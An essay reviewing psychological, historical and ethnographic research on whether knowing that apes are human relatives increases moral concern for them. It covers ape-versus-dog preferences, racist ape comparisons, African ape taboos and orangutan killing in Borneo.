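People tend to rank dogs above chimpanzees when a study doesn't describe either animal as having unusual mental abilities. *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People* (Caviola, Kahane and colleagues, 2020) reports ten studies, with 4,662 participants, on whether it is acceptable to harm a few individuals to save a larger number. People objected most strongly to sacrificing humans, then dogs, then chimpanzees, then pigs, and least to sacrificing objects.

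An experiment in Poland had a similar result. Children aged 6 to 9 and adults decided whether a runaway train should hit people or animals, and whether a person or an animal should get a snack. Both age groups favored humans over chimpanzees more strongly than over dogs. The researchers had predicted the opposite for the children, partly because chimpanzees are intelligent and closely related to humans.

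Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but Devaluing Animals*, tested whether the preference for dogs comes from feeling or from judgment. They encouraged some participants to rely on emotion and others on reason. In one study of 435 people, some participants chose between dogs and chimpanzees, elephants or pigs. The questions were about saving a life, helping an injured animal and donating to a charity. On a scale where 4 means no preference and 7 a definite preference for the dog, the average was 5.16 in the emotion group and 4.29 in the reason group.

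Participants liked dogs considerably more than the other animals but did not think dogs had higher moral status. Those who relied on emotion tended to choose the animal they liked more, while those who relied on reason tended to choose the one they thought mattered more morally. The emotional group may only have answered as they thought an emotional person would. Still, the results suggest that many people would save a dog first without believing it deserves priority.

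The published averages pool the three other animals, so they do not show how chimpanzees did alone. Another study in the same paper allows a rough estimate. In that study, dogs scored 6.15 against pigs when people went by emotion and 5.23 when they went by reason. If people in the pooled study rated dogs against pigs the same way, dogs would have averaged about 4.7 against chimpanzees and elephants under emotion, a slight preference for dogs, and about 3.8 under reason, a slight preference for the other two animals. The two studies had different participants and somewhat different questions, so the estimate could easily be off by enough to reverse the second result.

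People preferred humans over the same three animals more strongly when relying on reason (6.17) than when relying on emotion (5.70). The same was true when the only alternative was a highly intelligent chimpanzee (6.42 against 5.97). If people regarded kinship with chimpanzees as a good reason to care about them, one might expect reasoning to weaken the preference for humans.

Familiarity is the most likely reason people like dogs so much. It can even matter more than species: Caviola and colleagues cite research in which a significant number of people would save their own pet before a foreign tourist. But familiarity does not fully explain the preference for humans. In *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People*, people remained more willing to sacrifice animals than humans even when they felt more socially connected to the animals.

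### Children put humans first less often

The preference for humans is much weaker in children. In *Children prioritize humans over animals less than adults do*, Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2020) asked 207 American children aged 5 to 9 and 222 adults which of two sinking boats they would save. With one human on one boat and one dog on the other, 85 percent of adults saved the human and 8 percent saved the dog. Among children, 35 percent saved the human, 28 percent saved the dog and the rest could not decide. When the choice was between one human and 100 dogs, 71 percent of children saved the dogs, while 61 percent of adults saved the human.

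Children cared less about pigs than about dogs, but 18 percent of them chose to save a single pig over a single human, compared with 3 percent of adults. Children and adults gave similar ratings of how intelligent humans, dogs and pigs are and how much they can suffer, so different beliefs about animal minds do not explain the gap. In a second study, the researchers asked what a man who always does the right thing would do, and the answers were much the same, so the children were not only saying which animals they liked.

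Children who were regularly around dogs showed a weaker preference for humans over dogs than other children did. In the first study, they also showed a weaker preference for humans over pigs, which would suggest that affection for one species can spread to others, but this effect did not appear in the smaller second study. The children were not randomly assigned dogs, and families that keep dogs may already care more about animals.

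Children might save more animals than adults do because they care less about species or because they care less about intelligence. To test this, Caviola and colleagues told adults and children aged 6 to 10 a story about magical snow in *Becoming speciesist*. In the story, the snow had long ago made some humans and monkeys much smarter and others much less smart, and their descendants had inherited the change. Participants in the United States and Spain then chose whom to save. The table shows average choices on a scale from −1 (everyone saves the human) to 1 (everyone saves the monkey).

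| Choice | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart human or equally smart monkey | −0.62 | −0.14 | −0.60 | −0.18 |
| Less smart human or equally unintelligent monkey | −0.58 | 0.03 | −0.56 | −0.22 |
| Smart human or monkey smarter than any human | −0.20 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.45 |

Even when the human and the monkey were equally smart, adults favored the human much more than children did, so children seem to care less about species itself. The evidence on intelligence is less clear. American children gave it less weight than American adults did, but Spanish children and adults gave it about the same weight. The difference between age groups was also no longer significant when Spanish participants chose between one human and five monkeys.

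These studies suggest that the preference for humans grows with age, but none followed the same children into adulthood. Wilks and colleagues found no change between the ages of 5 and 9. They suspect the preference grows in adolescence, when young people learn how farms and laboratories use animals and adopt the common belief that humans are special.

*How children and adults value different animal lives* describes earlier research in which children cared more about mammals, such as dolphins, than about other animals, such as lizards. But a sense of kinship with apes does not seem to explain why children care more about animals than adults do, since the Polish children favored dogs over chimpanzees. Adults more often know that apes are their relatives, yet they put humans even further ahead than children do. If that knowledge increases concern for apes, other influences outweigh it.

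### Chimpanzees and digital humans

A simulated person would have a human mind without being biologically related to anyone. In a survey published on the blog Outpaced in July 2024, Lucius Caviola and Carter Allen compared concern for such beings with concern for chimpanzees. They asked about 400 Americans, representative of the country in age, gender and politics, to imagine digital humans, which are computer simulations of a human's entire body and brain with exactly the same capacity for suffering and pleasure as biological humans. On a scale from 0 (not bad at all) to 100 (as bad as harming a typical human), participants rated harming a digital human at 44.4 on average and harming a chimpanzee at 83.9.

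Participants did not accept that digital humans had minds like those of biological humans, so this result does not clearly show that biological kinship matters more than likeness of mind. They rated digital humans as more intelligent than chimpanzees (76.6 against 57.2), but as much less able to suffer (53.7 against 87.3), despite what the description said. Ratings of suffering predicted ratings of harm far better than ratings of intelligence did.

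Participants then had a short conversation with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. When it argued that harming digital humans would be as wrong as harming biological ones, the average harm rating for digital humans rose to 56.9, and participants also rated them as more able to suffer. Some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. In the *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, people had more moral concern for exact digital copies of human brains than for video game characters, which also suggests that likeness to humans matters among AIs.

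The high score for chimpanzees doesn't conflict with 78 percent of people saving a human before an equally intelligent chimpanzee. Wilks and colleagues point out that people who rate beings separately can give them all high marks. Someone can think harming a chimpanzee is almost as bad as harming a human and still always save the human.

Neither Atlans nor digital humans are biologically related to humans, yet participants ranked Atlans above monkeys and digital humans below chimpanzees. Relatedness cannot explain both results. Beliefs about minds come closer to explaining them, because participants thought Atlans were about as mentally capable as monkeys but doubted that a digital human could suffer. Familiarity, not relatedness, explains why people rank dogs above chimpanzees. Relatedness could be part of why people put humans first, but so could species membership alone. However, none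 of the experiments reminded participants that apes and monkeys are their relatives, and many may not have thought of it while choosing.

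## What happens when people learn that apes are their relatives

In the 1860s, readers in Europe and America began to learn that they might be related to apes. A change in how people treated apes would be some evidence that knowing about the kinship matters, but for about a century people went on shooting apes for museums and dressing them up for shows. They also used the comparison with apes to degrade other humans.

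### Linnaeus, Huxley and Darwin

People noticed that apes resemble humans long before they had a theory of descent to explain it. In 1735 the Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus put humans and apes in the same order. He told a colleague in 1747 that he knew of no feature to justify placing them in separate genera, but that theologians would turn on him if he called man an ape. Linnaeus believed that God had created the species, so for him the likeness did not imply a shared ancestor.

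The anatomist Thomas Henry Huxley, an ally of Darwin, compared the skulls, teeth, hands, feet and brains of humans and other primates in *Evidence as to Man's Place in Nature* (1863). He concluded that humans differ less from gorillas and chimpanzees than those apes differ from monkeys. He also assured his readers that a vast gulf separated civilized people from animals, and that man, whether or not he came from the brutes, was "not of them."

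In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin called the gorilla and the chimpanzee the nearest living relatives of humans and argued that the human mind differs from those of the higher animals only in degree. He also predicted that humans would exterminate the great apes, which would widen the gap between humans and the nearest surviving animal. He was making a point about gaps between living species and did not call on anyone to prevent the extermination.

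### What happened to the apes

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, already believed that species descend from earlier species when he went to Borneo in the 1850s. He measured 17 freshly killed orangutans there, many of which he had shot himself. After killing one female, he found her infant. He fed and washed it, and wrote about it affectionately. It died after about three months, and he kept its skin and skeleton.

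Kinship gave collectors a reason to kill apes, since museums wanted such specimens partly because apes were so close to humans. As late as 1921, Carl Akeley shot several mountain gorillas for the American Museum of Natural History. He wrote that he needed all his scientific ardor "to keep from feeling like a murderer." He then campaigned for a sanctuary, and Belgium created a national park in the Congo in 1925. Akeley already accepted evolution when he shot the gorillas. By his own account, he was troubled by the face of a dead gorilla, which reminded him of an amiable giant.

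Live apes became performers. London Zoo held chimpanzee tea parties from 1926, the Ringling circus toured with the gorilla Gargantua from 1938, and the chimpanzee J. Fred Muggs appeared on American breakfast television in the 1950s. Chimpanzees in clothes began advertising tea on British television in 1956. By then laboratories were using chimpanzees too. Audiences found the acts funny because chimpanzees look so much like people, but the resemblance seems to have done little to help the animals. Some people found the resemblance repellent. *Kweli Ndugu Yanga*, an essay on religious responses to humans being primates, discusses a passage in which the Anglican bishop Charles Gore called a chimpanzee "so monstrous."

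An experiment suggests that such performances reduce concern. Researchers showed 165 people a series of commercials that included either chimpanzees as entertainers, an appeal for chimpanzee conservation or footage of chimpanzees behaving naturally. According to Duke Today (2011), people who watched the entertainers became less concerned about the risks chimpanzees face and were the least likely to give part of their pay to a conservation charity. If looking human were enough to produce concern, the entertainers should have increased it, since a chimpanzee in clothes looks more human than one in a forest. The researchers' explanation was that viewers come to see chimpanzees as suitable pets and don't realize that they are endangered.

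Apes gained legal protection late, and the early measures did not single them out as relatives. The British Parliament banned cruelty to cattle in 1822 and to dogs in 1835, decades before Darwin published his theory. It did not protect captive wild animals until 1900, and that law covered lions as well as chimpanzees. In the same year, the colonial powers signed a convention in London that would have banned the hunting of gorillas and chimpanzees in Africa, but it never took effect. The convention listed them because they were rare, alongside giraffes and pygmy hippopotamuses.

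The treatment of apes began to improve more broadly after 1960, when Jane Goodall started her study of wild chimpanzees in Tanzania. London Zoo ended its tea parties in 1972, and an international treaty on wildlife trade restricted the sale of wild apes in the 1970s. By then the public had known about common descent for a century, but films and articles about individual chimpanzees with names and families were new. Concern was also growing for whales and elephants, which are not close relatives of humans.

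Given this history, learning that apes are relatives probably doesn't have a strong, quick effect on how people treat them. A slow effect is harder to rule out, because many people rejected evolution for decades, few had seen an ape behave normally, and nobody can know how people would have treated chimpanzees in the twentieth century without Darwin.

### Lowering people instead of raising apes

In September 1906 the Bronx Zoo in New York exhibited Ota Benga, a young Mbuti man from the Congo, in its monkey house with an orangutan named Dohong. The American explorer Samuel Verner had bought Benga from slave traders and first put him on show at the 1904 World's Fair in St. Louis. Thousands came to see him at the zoo. A group of Black ministers protested that their race was "depressed enough, without exhibiting one of us with the apes." They also objected because they thought the exhibit was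 a demonstration of Darwin's theory. The New York Times answered that evolution was no more debatable than the multiplication table. The zoo ended the display within weeks, and Benga killed himself in Virginia ten years later.

Common descent does not support such a display, because all living humans are equally related to orangutans, much as two sisters are equally related to their cousin. The display made sense only to people who pictured evolution as a ladder, with apes at the bottom and some human groups just above them. Darwin had encouraged that picture when he predicted the extermination of the apes and described the existing gap between humans and apes as the one separating Black Africans or Aboriginal Australians from the gorilla.

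The insult of comparing Black people to apes is older than the theory of evolution. In *Not Yet Human*, Goff, Eberhardt and colleagues (2008) trace it to early European travel writing, including a Dutch book of 1688, and argue that biological theories of race later made it more popular. Their experiments suggest that many Americans still make the association without being aware of it.

In one experiment, 121 male students at Stanford looked at a screen on which photographs of faces flashed for 30 milliseconds, too briefly to notice. They then watched blurred drawings of animals become clearer over 41 frames and pressed a key once they recognized the animal. On average they recognized apes after 20.2 frames if the faces were Black, 22.8 if there were no faces and 26.2 if the faces were white. White and non-white students showed the same pattern, though only seven of the students were Black.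 In another experiment, 65 white students were faster to pair Black names with ape words than with the names of big cats, even though other students associated big cats more strongly than apes with violence and Africa. Only 9 percent said they knew of a stereotype that likened Black people to apes.

To test for an effect on judgment, Goff and colleagues then flashed either ape words or big-cat words at 115 white male students and showed them a video of police beating a suspect. Students who believed the suspect was Black rated the violence as more justified after ape words (3.88 on a scale from 1 to 7) than after big-cat words (2.90). When they believed the suspect was white, the words made no significant difference.

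The researchers also examined newspaper coverage of 153 defendants in Philadelphia who faced a possible death sentence between 1979 and 1999. Articles about Black defendants contained an average of 8.5 words associated with apes, compared with 2.2 for white defendants. After the researchers controlled for the severity of the crime and other factors, coverage of Black defendants who were sentenced to death averaged 12.7 such words, compared with 6.2 for those who were spared. Only 15 of the defendants were white, however, and the word list included "predator," "hunt" and "stampede," which readers could easily connect with other animals. The laboratory results also call for more caution than their statistics suggest, because many experiments that relied on briefly flashed words or pictures have failed to replicate. Goff, Jackson and colleagues' later paper *The Essence of Innocence* used police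 records and found that the association between Black people and apes predicted racial disparities in police violence toward children.

Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues (2015), in *The Ascent of Man*, showed participants the popular picture of a stooped, ape-like figure gradually becoming an upright human and asked them to place groups of people along it. Across seven studies in three countries, participants who placed a group lower were more hostile to it, even after the researchers accounted for ordinary prejudice. The ratings became more extreme immediately after the Boston Marathon bombing and a terrorist attack in Woolwich, London, and they strongly predicted support for torture and retaliation. Kellogg Insight's *The Danger of Dehumanizing Others* reports that they also predicted support for drone attacks against Arabs.

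Comparing people to apes would not express contempt if apes had high standing. Eberhardt (2014) suggests that popular ideas about human evolution may help sustain the association between Black people and apes. If so, it matters a great deal whether people learn to picture evolution as a ladder or as a family tree, because only the ladder invites ranking.

### Animals like humans, or humans like animals

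An Australian advertisement for red meat showed the actor Sam Neill dancing with an orangutan and explaining that humans eat meat by instinct. In *When Closing the Human–Animal Divide Expands Moral Concern*, Bastian, Costello and colleagues (2012) wondered why stressing our likeness to animals would help to sell meat. They proposed that the effect depends on whether animals are compared to humans or humans to animals.

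Their explanation relies on the psychologist Amos Tversky's theory of similarity. When people judge how similar one thing is to another, they pay most attention to the features that the first has and the second lacks. Because people know a great deal about humans, asking them how humans resemble animals brings to mind many things that only humans do, and the two seem far apart. When asked how animals resemble humans, they think of fewer features that only animals have, and shared ones such as feeling pain stand out.

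In the first study, 36 Australian students wrote essays on how humans and animals are similar, then marked which of 26 animals they felt obliged to show concern for. Those who had mainly described animals as human-like marked 20.4 on average, and those who had described humans as animal-like marked 14.1. The students chose their own approach, so those who already cared about animals may have been more likely to describe them as human-like. In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned students to read an editorial describing either animals as human-like or humans as animal-like. Among the 49 students they analyzed, the first group marked 15.0 animals on average and the second marked 10.1, but the first group's editorial also said that animals make choices and understand cause and effect.

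The third study, with 109 Canadian students, avoided both problems by randomly assigning only an essay question. A control group wrote about telephones and computers.

| Essay question | Animals given concern | Speciesism (1–5) | Concern for minorities (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes animals similar to humans? | 14.6 | 2.15 | 82.8 |
| What makes humans similar to animals? | 10.7 | 2.61 | 71.4 |
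| What makes telephones similar to computers? | 10.9 | 2.54 | 77.0 |

Describing animals as similar to humans raised concern for animals, while describing humans as similar to animals had about the same effect as the control task, writing about telephones. The last column shows how willing participants were to stand up for groups such as immigrants and Muslims. The two groups who wrote about animals differed significantly on this measure, but neither differed significantly from the control group.

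People usually describe common descent by saying that humans are apes or came from them. This likens humans to animals, a comparison that had no effect in the experiments. Saying that chimpanzees are like us might do more. But the experiments were about animals in general, and students could fill their essays with hunger, play and pain without mentioning ancestry. In the first two studies, the essay or editorial worked partly by leading students to think a cow or sheep had more feeling. This is better evidence that perceived minds matter than that kinship does. The samples were also small, and the researchers measured concern only minutes after the reading or writing.

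People can also find it unpleasant to be reminded that they are animals. According to terror management theory, people protect themselves from the thought of death by seeing themselves as more than mortal bodies, and their likeness to animals threatens that view. *I am not an animal* (2001) reports that people reminded of death were more disgusted by animals and bodily products.

In *Humans rule!*, Beatson and Halloran (2007) showed some students a video that emphasized their animal nature, asked others a question about their own death, and did both with the rest. According to The Psychologist's summary, attitudes to animals worsened only among students who received both reminders and did not have high self-esteem. Students given only one reminder had more positive attitudes. The researchers advised campaigners to present the connection between humans and animals in a "non-threatening manner."

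However, reminders of death may affect attitudes toward animals even without reminders that humans are animals. PsyPost describes five later experiments with more than 700 participants in which thinking about death increased support for killing animals, even after the researchers controlled for how similar to animals participants thought humans were. A campaign that introduces chimpanzees as dying relatives could therefore provoke some of the defensiveness it is meant to overcome, though nobody seems to have tested that.

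### Belief in evolution and prejudice

All these experiments concern likeness. Syropoulos, Lifshin and colleagues (2022), in *Bigotry and the human-animal divide*, studied belief in shared ancestry itself, but measured attitudes toward other people rather than apes. They expected people who believe in a common ancestor to identify more with humanity as a whole.

The surveys fit that expectation. Dolan (2022) reports in *People who reject the theory of human evolution tend to have more bigoted attitudes* that among 8,963 Americans, those who believed that humans developed from earlier animals expressed less prejudice, even after the researchers controlled for education, religiosity, politics, income and gender. The pattern was similar among 21,827 Christians in 19 Eastern European countries and 28,004 Muslims in 25 countries. These results count against the idea that accepting evolution generally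 makes people more racist. But people who accept evolution may be more open to new ideas or more trusting of scientists, and controlling for education and religion would not fully remove those differences.

The researchers therefore ran an experiment with 1,279 Americans. Some read that humans evolved from animals, some read about how money evolved from coins to paper, and some read nothing. Reading about human evolution did not directly reduce prejudice. Participants who believed more strongly in evolution after the reading were less prejudiced, which the researchers took as evidence of an indirect effect. However, they had randomly assigned only the text, so the people it persuaded may already have been less prejudiced. The experiment gives little support for one researcher's suggestion, in UMass Amherst's *Disbelief in Human Evolution Linked to Greater Prejudice and Racism*, that teaching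 evolution may make society more harmonious.

### Telling enemies that they are genetic relatives

The closest experiments tested the effect of telling people that they are related to another human group. In *Living in a Genetic World*, Kimel, Huesmann and colleagues (2016) gave Jewish and Arab participants news articles, adapted from a BBC report, which claimed either that Jews and Arabs were "genetic brothers" or that they were not. They presented the studies as memory tests so that participants would be less likely to guess what answers the researchers wanted.

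The first study included 123 Jewish and 57 Arab students in Michigan. Participants rated typical members of both groups on qualities such as friendliness, and the researchers measured bias against the other group by subtracting each participant's rating of their own group from their rating of the other. This bias averaged 0.95 points after the "brothers" article and 1.39 after the opposite one. A test of automatic associations showed no difference.

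The second study measured aggression. The researchers told 113 Jewish students that they were competing in a reaction game against someone with the last name Mohammed, and let them choose how loud a blast of noise the loser would hear. The scale ran from 0 to 10, where 10 was about as loud as a fire alarm. Before the opponent had done anything to them, students who had read that Jews and Arabs were related chose 3.6 on average, and the others chose 4.5.

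Neither study had a neutral article, so the difference could have arisen because learning of kinship reduced hostility or because reading a denial of it increased hostility. The researchers added a neutral article in an online study of 189 American Jews. Support for peace negotiations with the Palestinians, on a scale from 1 to 10, averaged 6.72 after the "brothers" article, 6.09 after the "not brothers" article and 6.08 after the neutral one. This suggests that learning of kinship increased support, but the differences fell just short of statistical significance.

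On commuter trains in Israel, however, Jewish passengers who read the "brothers" article did not believe in more genetic similarity than those who read a neutral article, perhaps because they already took the similarity for granted. Passengers who read that Jews and Arabs were genetically distinct supported political compromise less than the other two groups combined, by 0.88 points on a six-point scale, and supported harming Palestinians for military ends more, by 0.81 points. Only 93 of the 184 recruits passed the attention checks, and the researchers decided to combine the two groups after seeing that they held similar beliefs, so the finding needs replication.

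Statements about ancestry can apparently change how people treat one another, at least for a few minutes. The findings give less reason to expect the same effect for apes. Most educated adults have already heard that chimpanzees are their relatives, so they are in roughly the same position as the Israeli passengers, for whom hearing about shared ancestry again changed little. The articles were also about people, whose human status was never in doubt, whereas a chimpanzee described as a "genetic brother" is still not human. The experiments on saving humans and chimpanzees suggest that this difference matters a lot.

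### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to change only what people believe about their kinship with apes and then measure their concern for apes. Phillips (2013) asked participants about common ancestry, and only 19 percent agreed that humans share an ancestor with mushrooms. Phillips also asked about a "feeling of relatedness," which is different from moral concern.

Researchers could adapt the news-article design without inventing any figures. Some participants would read that humans and chimpanzees share 98.8 percent of their DNA, others would read the 85 percent figure, and a third group would get no figure. Everyone would watch the same film of a chimpanzee and then divide real money between an ape sanctuary, a dog shelter and themselves. If the higher figure raised donations to the sanctuary, the researchers would still have to check whether it did so only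 by making chimpanzees seem cleverer.

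## Communities that regard apes as kin, and the killing of apes

Some communities in central and west Africa regard apes as relatives for reasons unrelated to the theory of evolution, and they believe the kinship is much closer than evolution implies. They may see a bonobo as humanity's elder brother, or a chimpanzee as a dead ancestor of people living nearby. If belief in kinship makes people care about apes, these communities should treat apes better than neighbors who live beside the same species but do not hold the belief.

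### Bonobos as elder brothers

The Bongando, roughly half a million people, live in and around Wamba in the Democratic Republic of Congo. *Taboo of Eating Bonobo among the Bongando People in the Wamba Region* (Lingomo and Kimura, 2009) describes how they think about bonobos. Lingomo is himself a Bongando from the next village. The Bongando class bonobos with humans, and their word for animals does not include them. One Bongando name for the bonobo comes from a verb meaning "to miss" or "to block," because they think it missed becoming human. In their legends, humans and bonobos have the same father and mother. The bonobo was the elder brother, and he left for the forest after the man teased him for failing to make a fire. One lineage traces its descent to a woman who married a bonobo.

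Many Bongando food taboos apply only to men, women or children, but nobody may eat bonobo. People who eat forbidden meat may miss their chance to marry, and neighbors often suspect them of sorcery. The Bongando make drums from bonobo skin and medicine from the bones, but usually only from animals they find dead.

In 1991 and again in 2007, Lingomo asked most of the adults in one village whether they ate bonobo meat or would eat it if someone served it.

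| Year | Men who would eat it | Women who would eat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 29 of 74 (39.2%) | 2 of 82 (2.4%) |
| 2007 | 39 of 105 (37.1%) | 4 of 127 (3.1%) |

A typical refusal was "Don't ask such a thing! That's not food." Even so, more than a third of the men were willing to break the rule against eating bonobo, though they rarely did. They had eaten it two or three times a year in the 1970s and 1980s and hardly ever by the 2000s, probably because few bonobos were left nearby and conservation work was starting to have an effect. Of the 117 people Lingomo interviewed both times, five had stopped eating bonobo and none had started.

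The gap between men and women may exist because women are more afraid of the consequences. The Bongando believe that a woman who touches bonobo skin may give birth to a baby that looks like a bonobo. Belief in kinship does not easily explain the gap, since in the legends bonobos are related to both men and women.

The villagers blame outsiders for weakening the taboo. They recall that the first person to eat bonobo near Wamba was an engineer from another ethnic group, in the 1960s. In the 1970s a mission teacher, also an outsider, gave villagers shotguns to kill bonobos, and the villagers were so astonished that they hid in their houses. Later, during the civil war, soldiers handed out guns to get bushmeat and the coffee trade collapsed, so villagers began carrying smoked meat 400 kilometers to the city of Kisangani to sell. The bonobo population around Wamba has fallen since 1991.

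### Ancestors on the hill at Bossou

Bossou is a village of about 2,000 people in southeastern Guinea, beside a hill where a small community of chimpanzees lives. According to Green Corridor's *People Of Bossou*, the villagers, who belong to the Manon people, regard these chimpanzees as their reincarnated ancestors. Yamakoshi and Leblan's *Conflicts between indigenous and scientific concepts of landscape management for wildlife conservation* reports more than one local explanation for the ban on hunting or eating the chimpanzees. Many villagers say that the founding clan had such a ban and that later arrivals adopted it. Others say the chimpanzees are former inhabitants who changed their form.

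People elsewhere in southeastern Guinea widely hunt chimpanzees for meat, so the ban at Bossou makes a real difference. A French naturalist noticed it in 1942, and ten years later an anthropologist wrote that the government had no need to protect chimpanzees there. The ban outlasted the socialist government of Sékou Touré, which outlawed animist rites. Villagers tolerate some loss of crops, which they regard as something like an offering to their ancestors. The chimpanzee community remained at around 20 for many years.

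The villagers respect the chimpanzees but have disagreed with the people who study them. In the early 1990s researchers paid farmers to stop cultivating the slopes of the hill so that the forest could spread. After the state opened a research institute in the village, 16 households began clearing that forest in 2002. They said they needed the land, but Yamakoshi and Leblan think they mainly wanted to keep control over matters such as tourism income. The village later won half of that income. One protest leader kept clearing land and was jailed for it every year. He argued that fields were good for the chimpanzees, which could eat the corn and cassava there. This argument served his own interests, but it may have been partly right, since Yamakoshi and Leblan suggest that a belt of fields would keep the chimpanzees farther from the village and reduce attacks and the spread of disease.

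Chimpanzee attacks have tested the villagers' tolerance. *Attacks on local persons by chimpanzees in Bossou, Republic of Guinea* records 11 attacks between 1995 and 2009, mostly on children and none fatal. In September 2024 a woman said that a chimpanzee had bitten her in a cassava field and carried her baby into the forest. Reuters (2024) reported that after people found the child's body, an angry crowd ransacked the research center and burned equipment and documents.

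### Gorillas that share a person's spirit

In the Lebialem highlands of Cameroon, people believe that a gorilla and a person can share a spirit, and that killing the gorilla also kills the person. Gorilla Journal's *Gorilla Folk Filmmaking in the Cross River Headwaters* reports that a chief died in 2013 soon after nearby villagers killed a gorilla, and that residents connected the two deaths. The gorillas there are Cross River gorillas, the rarest subspecies.

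Denis Ndeloh Etiendem interviewed 184 people in five of these villages. According to Mongabay (2017), he found that hunting gorillas was taboo in all five. But *The Power of Local Stories in Lebialem, Cameroon*, in Gorilla Journal, includes a story he recorded in the same villages about the feast held when a hunter killed a gorilla. The villagers gathered to sing the hunter's praises, and the chief's notables divided the meat. The chief kept the heart, which people could use with herbs to free anyone who had shared a spirit with the gorilla. Belief in this bond apparently did not always keep villagers from eating gorillas. Etiendem takes the ceremony as a sign that such kills were rare and sacred, and thinks the restraint disappeared once outsiders brought guns and people could sell the meat.

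One woman's forgiveness of a gorilla may have come partly from concern for people. She told Etiendem that she forgave the gorilla for destroying her plantains because that was its way of finding food. But she also said that a hunter had once killed a gorilla whose spirit belonged to the village's best herbalist, and that the herbalist had died. When Etiendem retold her story in Yaoundé, the capital, one listener concluded that she was willing to lose her crops to save a human life.

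The gorillas have also had protection that does not require anyone to regard them as kin. The steep terrain in Lebialem has discouraged commercial logging. CIFOR's *Cooperation, education and enforcement key to Cross River gorilla survival* reports that chiefs elsewhere in Cameroon banned the killing of gorillas after hearing how few were left. On the Nigerian side of the border, traditional landowners in the Mbe Mountains formed an association to look after the forest. Mongabay's *In Nigeria, hunters turn into guardians of the rarest gorilla on Earth* (2019) describes the association's work with conservation groups, which also try to improve local incomes.

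### Kinship, fear or custom

The best comparison comes from the area around Wamba, where Lingomo and Kimura name seven ethnic groups that live around the Bongando and all eat bonobo. The Bongando have a special word for being hungry for meat, and those who eat bonobo say that it tastes very good, so low hunting value does not explain why most of them leave bonobos alone. Research money does not explain it either, since Japanese primatologists chose Wamba in 1973 partly because the taboo already existed. At Bossou, the ban was on record more than 30 years before long-term research began in 1976. Jobs and tourism may have helped to maintain both rules, but they did not create them.

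It is harder to show that kinship is the reason for the rules. Lingomo and Kimura think the Bongando avoid bonobo meat mainly because bonobos resemble people, in their fingernails, ears and teeth and in how mothers carry their young. But they add that people commonly notice this resemblance wherever bonobos or chimpanzees live, and they cannot explain why only the Bongando, among nearby groups, have kept the taboo. The Bongando say only that it comes from their ancestors. The legends could have arisen later to explain a rule people already followed.

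Other communities see apes as close to human and draw different conclusions. Oishi's *Human-Gorilla and Gorilla-Human* describes the Baka and Bakwele of southeastern Cameroon, who see gorillas as both food and the counterparts of humans. Yamakoshi and Leblan report that people in the mostly Muslim west of Guinea often believe that chimpanzees are humans whom God turned into repulsive creatures for committing some crime. This belief makes the chimpanzees' human origin a reason to look down on them.

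Fear also explains much of the restraint. Most of the Bongando who had given up bonobo meat cited their own or someone else's illness, a relative's death or a fear of aging faster. Only one mentioned guilt, and one had decided to protect bonobos after joining a conservation group. Leaving bonobos alone for fear of illness is not moral concern for them, and it protects them only as long as people believe in the punishment.

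The Bongando are probably not the only people with such a taboo, although Lingomo and Kimura thought they were. The Bonobo Conservation Initiative, a charity, works with a Bakela community that says bonobos are related to its ancestors and refuses to hunt them. In its surveys, the charity generally finds fewer bonobos where people have no taboo, as one would expect if taboos protect them. But war, migration and the meat trade bring in hunters and weaken traditional beliefs, so they could explain part of the difference.

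There is fairly good evidence that taboos have protected apes, but only weak evidence that people follow the taboos because they believe apes are kin. These cases also provide little evidence about the effect of evolutionary kinship. An ape believed to share a living neighbor's spirit, or to have once been a villager, is a much closer relative than one related to humans only through an ancestor that lived millions of years ago.

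### How many apes are left

Apes are in steep decline, despite any local protection they have had. *Concerted conservation actions to support chimpanzee cultures* puts the number of chimpanzees at fewer than 460,000, down from one or two million historically. The western subspecies, which includes the chimpanzees of Bossou, has done worst. *Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution in the Seringbara Region* (Degrève, Erazo and colleagues, 2026) gives an estimate of 52,800 western chimpanzees, after a fall of 80 percent between 1990 and 2014. Only about 200 to 300 Cross River gorillas were left in 2017, according to Mongabay.

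The International Union for Conservation of Nature's Red List ranks species by their risk of extinction. It lists both gorilla species, all three orangutan species and western chimpanzees as Critically Endangered, the last category before extinction in the wild. It lists bonobos and the other three chimpanzee subspecies as Endangered.

The largest recorded loss of apes in a short time was in Borneo. Voigt, Wich and colleagues (2018), in *Global demand for natural resources eliminated more than 100,000 Bornean orangutans*, estimated that the island lost more than that number between 1999 and 2015. They used field surveys, satellite data and a model of where orangutans live.

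### Why people kill orangutans

Conservationists often attribute the killing of orangutans to conflict with farmers, who shoot hungry orangutans that come into their fields after loggers and planters clear the forest. Davis, Mengersen and colleagues (2013) tested this explanation in *It's Not Just Conflict That Motivates Killing of Orangutans*, using interviews from more than 450 villages in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo. Of the 4,839 people who answered when asked if they had ever killed an orangutan, 97 percent said they had not. The researchers analyzed the reasons of 143 who had, after excluding people who could not reliably identify an orangutan.

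| Main reason | People who gave it | Orangutans they killed |
|---|---|---|
| To eat it | 80 | 146 |
| Fear or self-defense | 22 | 29 |
| It was damaging crops | 12 | 25 |
| Accident while hunting other animals | 7 | 14 |
| Traditional medicine | 5 | 24 |
| To capture an infant | 5 | 6 |
| Sport | 4 | 9 |
| Other trade in animals or meat | 3 | 66 |
| It interrupted forestry work | 3 | 3 |
| Someone paid or forced them | 2 | 6 |

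More than half of the people who had killed orangutans had done so for food. Twenty-seven percent had killed because of conflict, which included fear, crop damage, forestry and payment, and they had killed 19 percent of the orangutans. Three people who traded in animals or meat had killed a fifth of the orangutans. The table leaves out one man who said he had killed 100 orangutans for medicine, because his answer would have distorted the results.

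Davis and colleagues estimated from these interviews that villagers in Kalimantan had killed between 44,170 and 66,570 orangutans during their hunting lives. This estimate is uncertain because it is based on so few hunters and because people may not admit to a crime. Still, an earlier analysis of the same survey, *Quantifying Killing of Orangutans and Human-Orangutan Conflict in Kalimantan, Indonesia*, concluded that villagers had killed an average of 1,950 to 3,100 a year, enough to threaten the survival of orangutans there. Orangutans breed so slowly that a small minority of villagers can wipe out a population by hunting.

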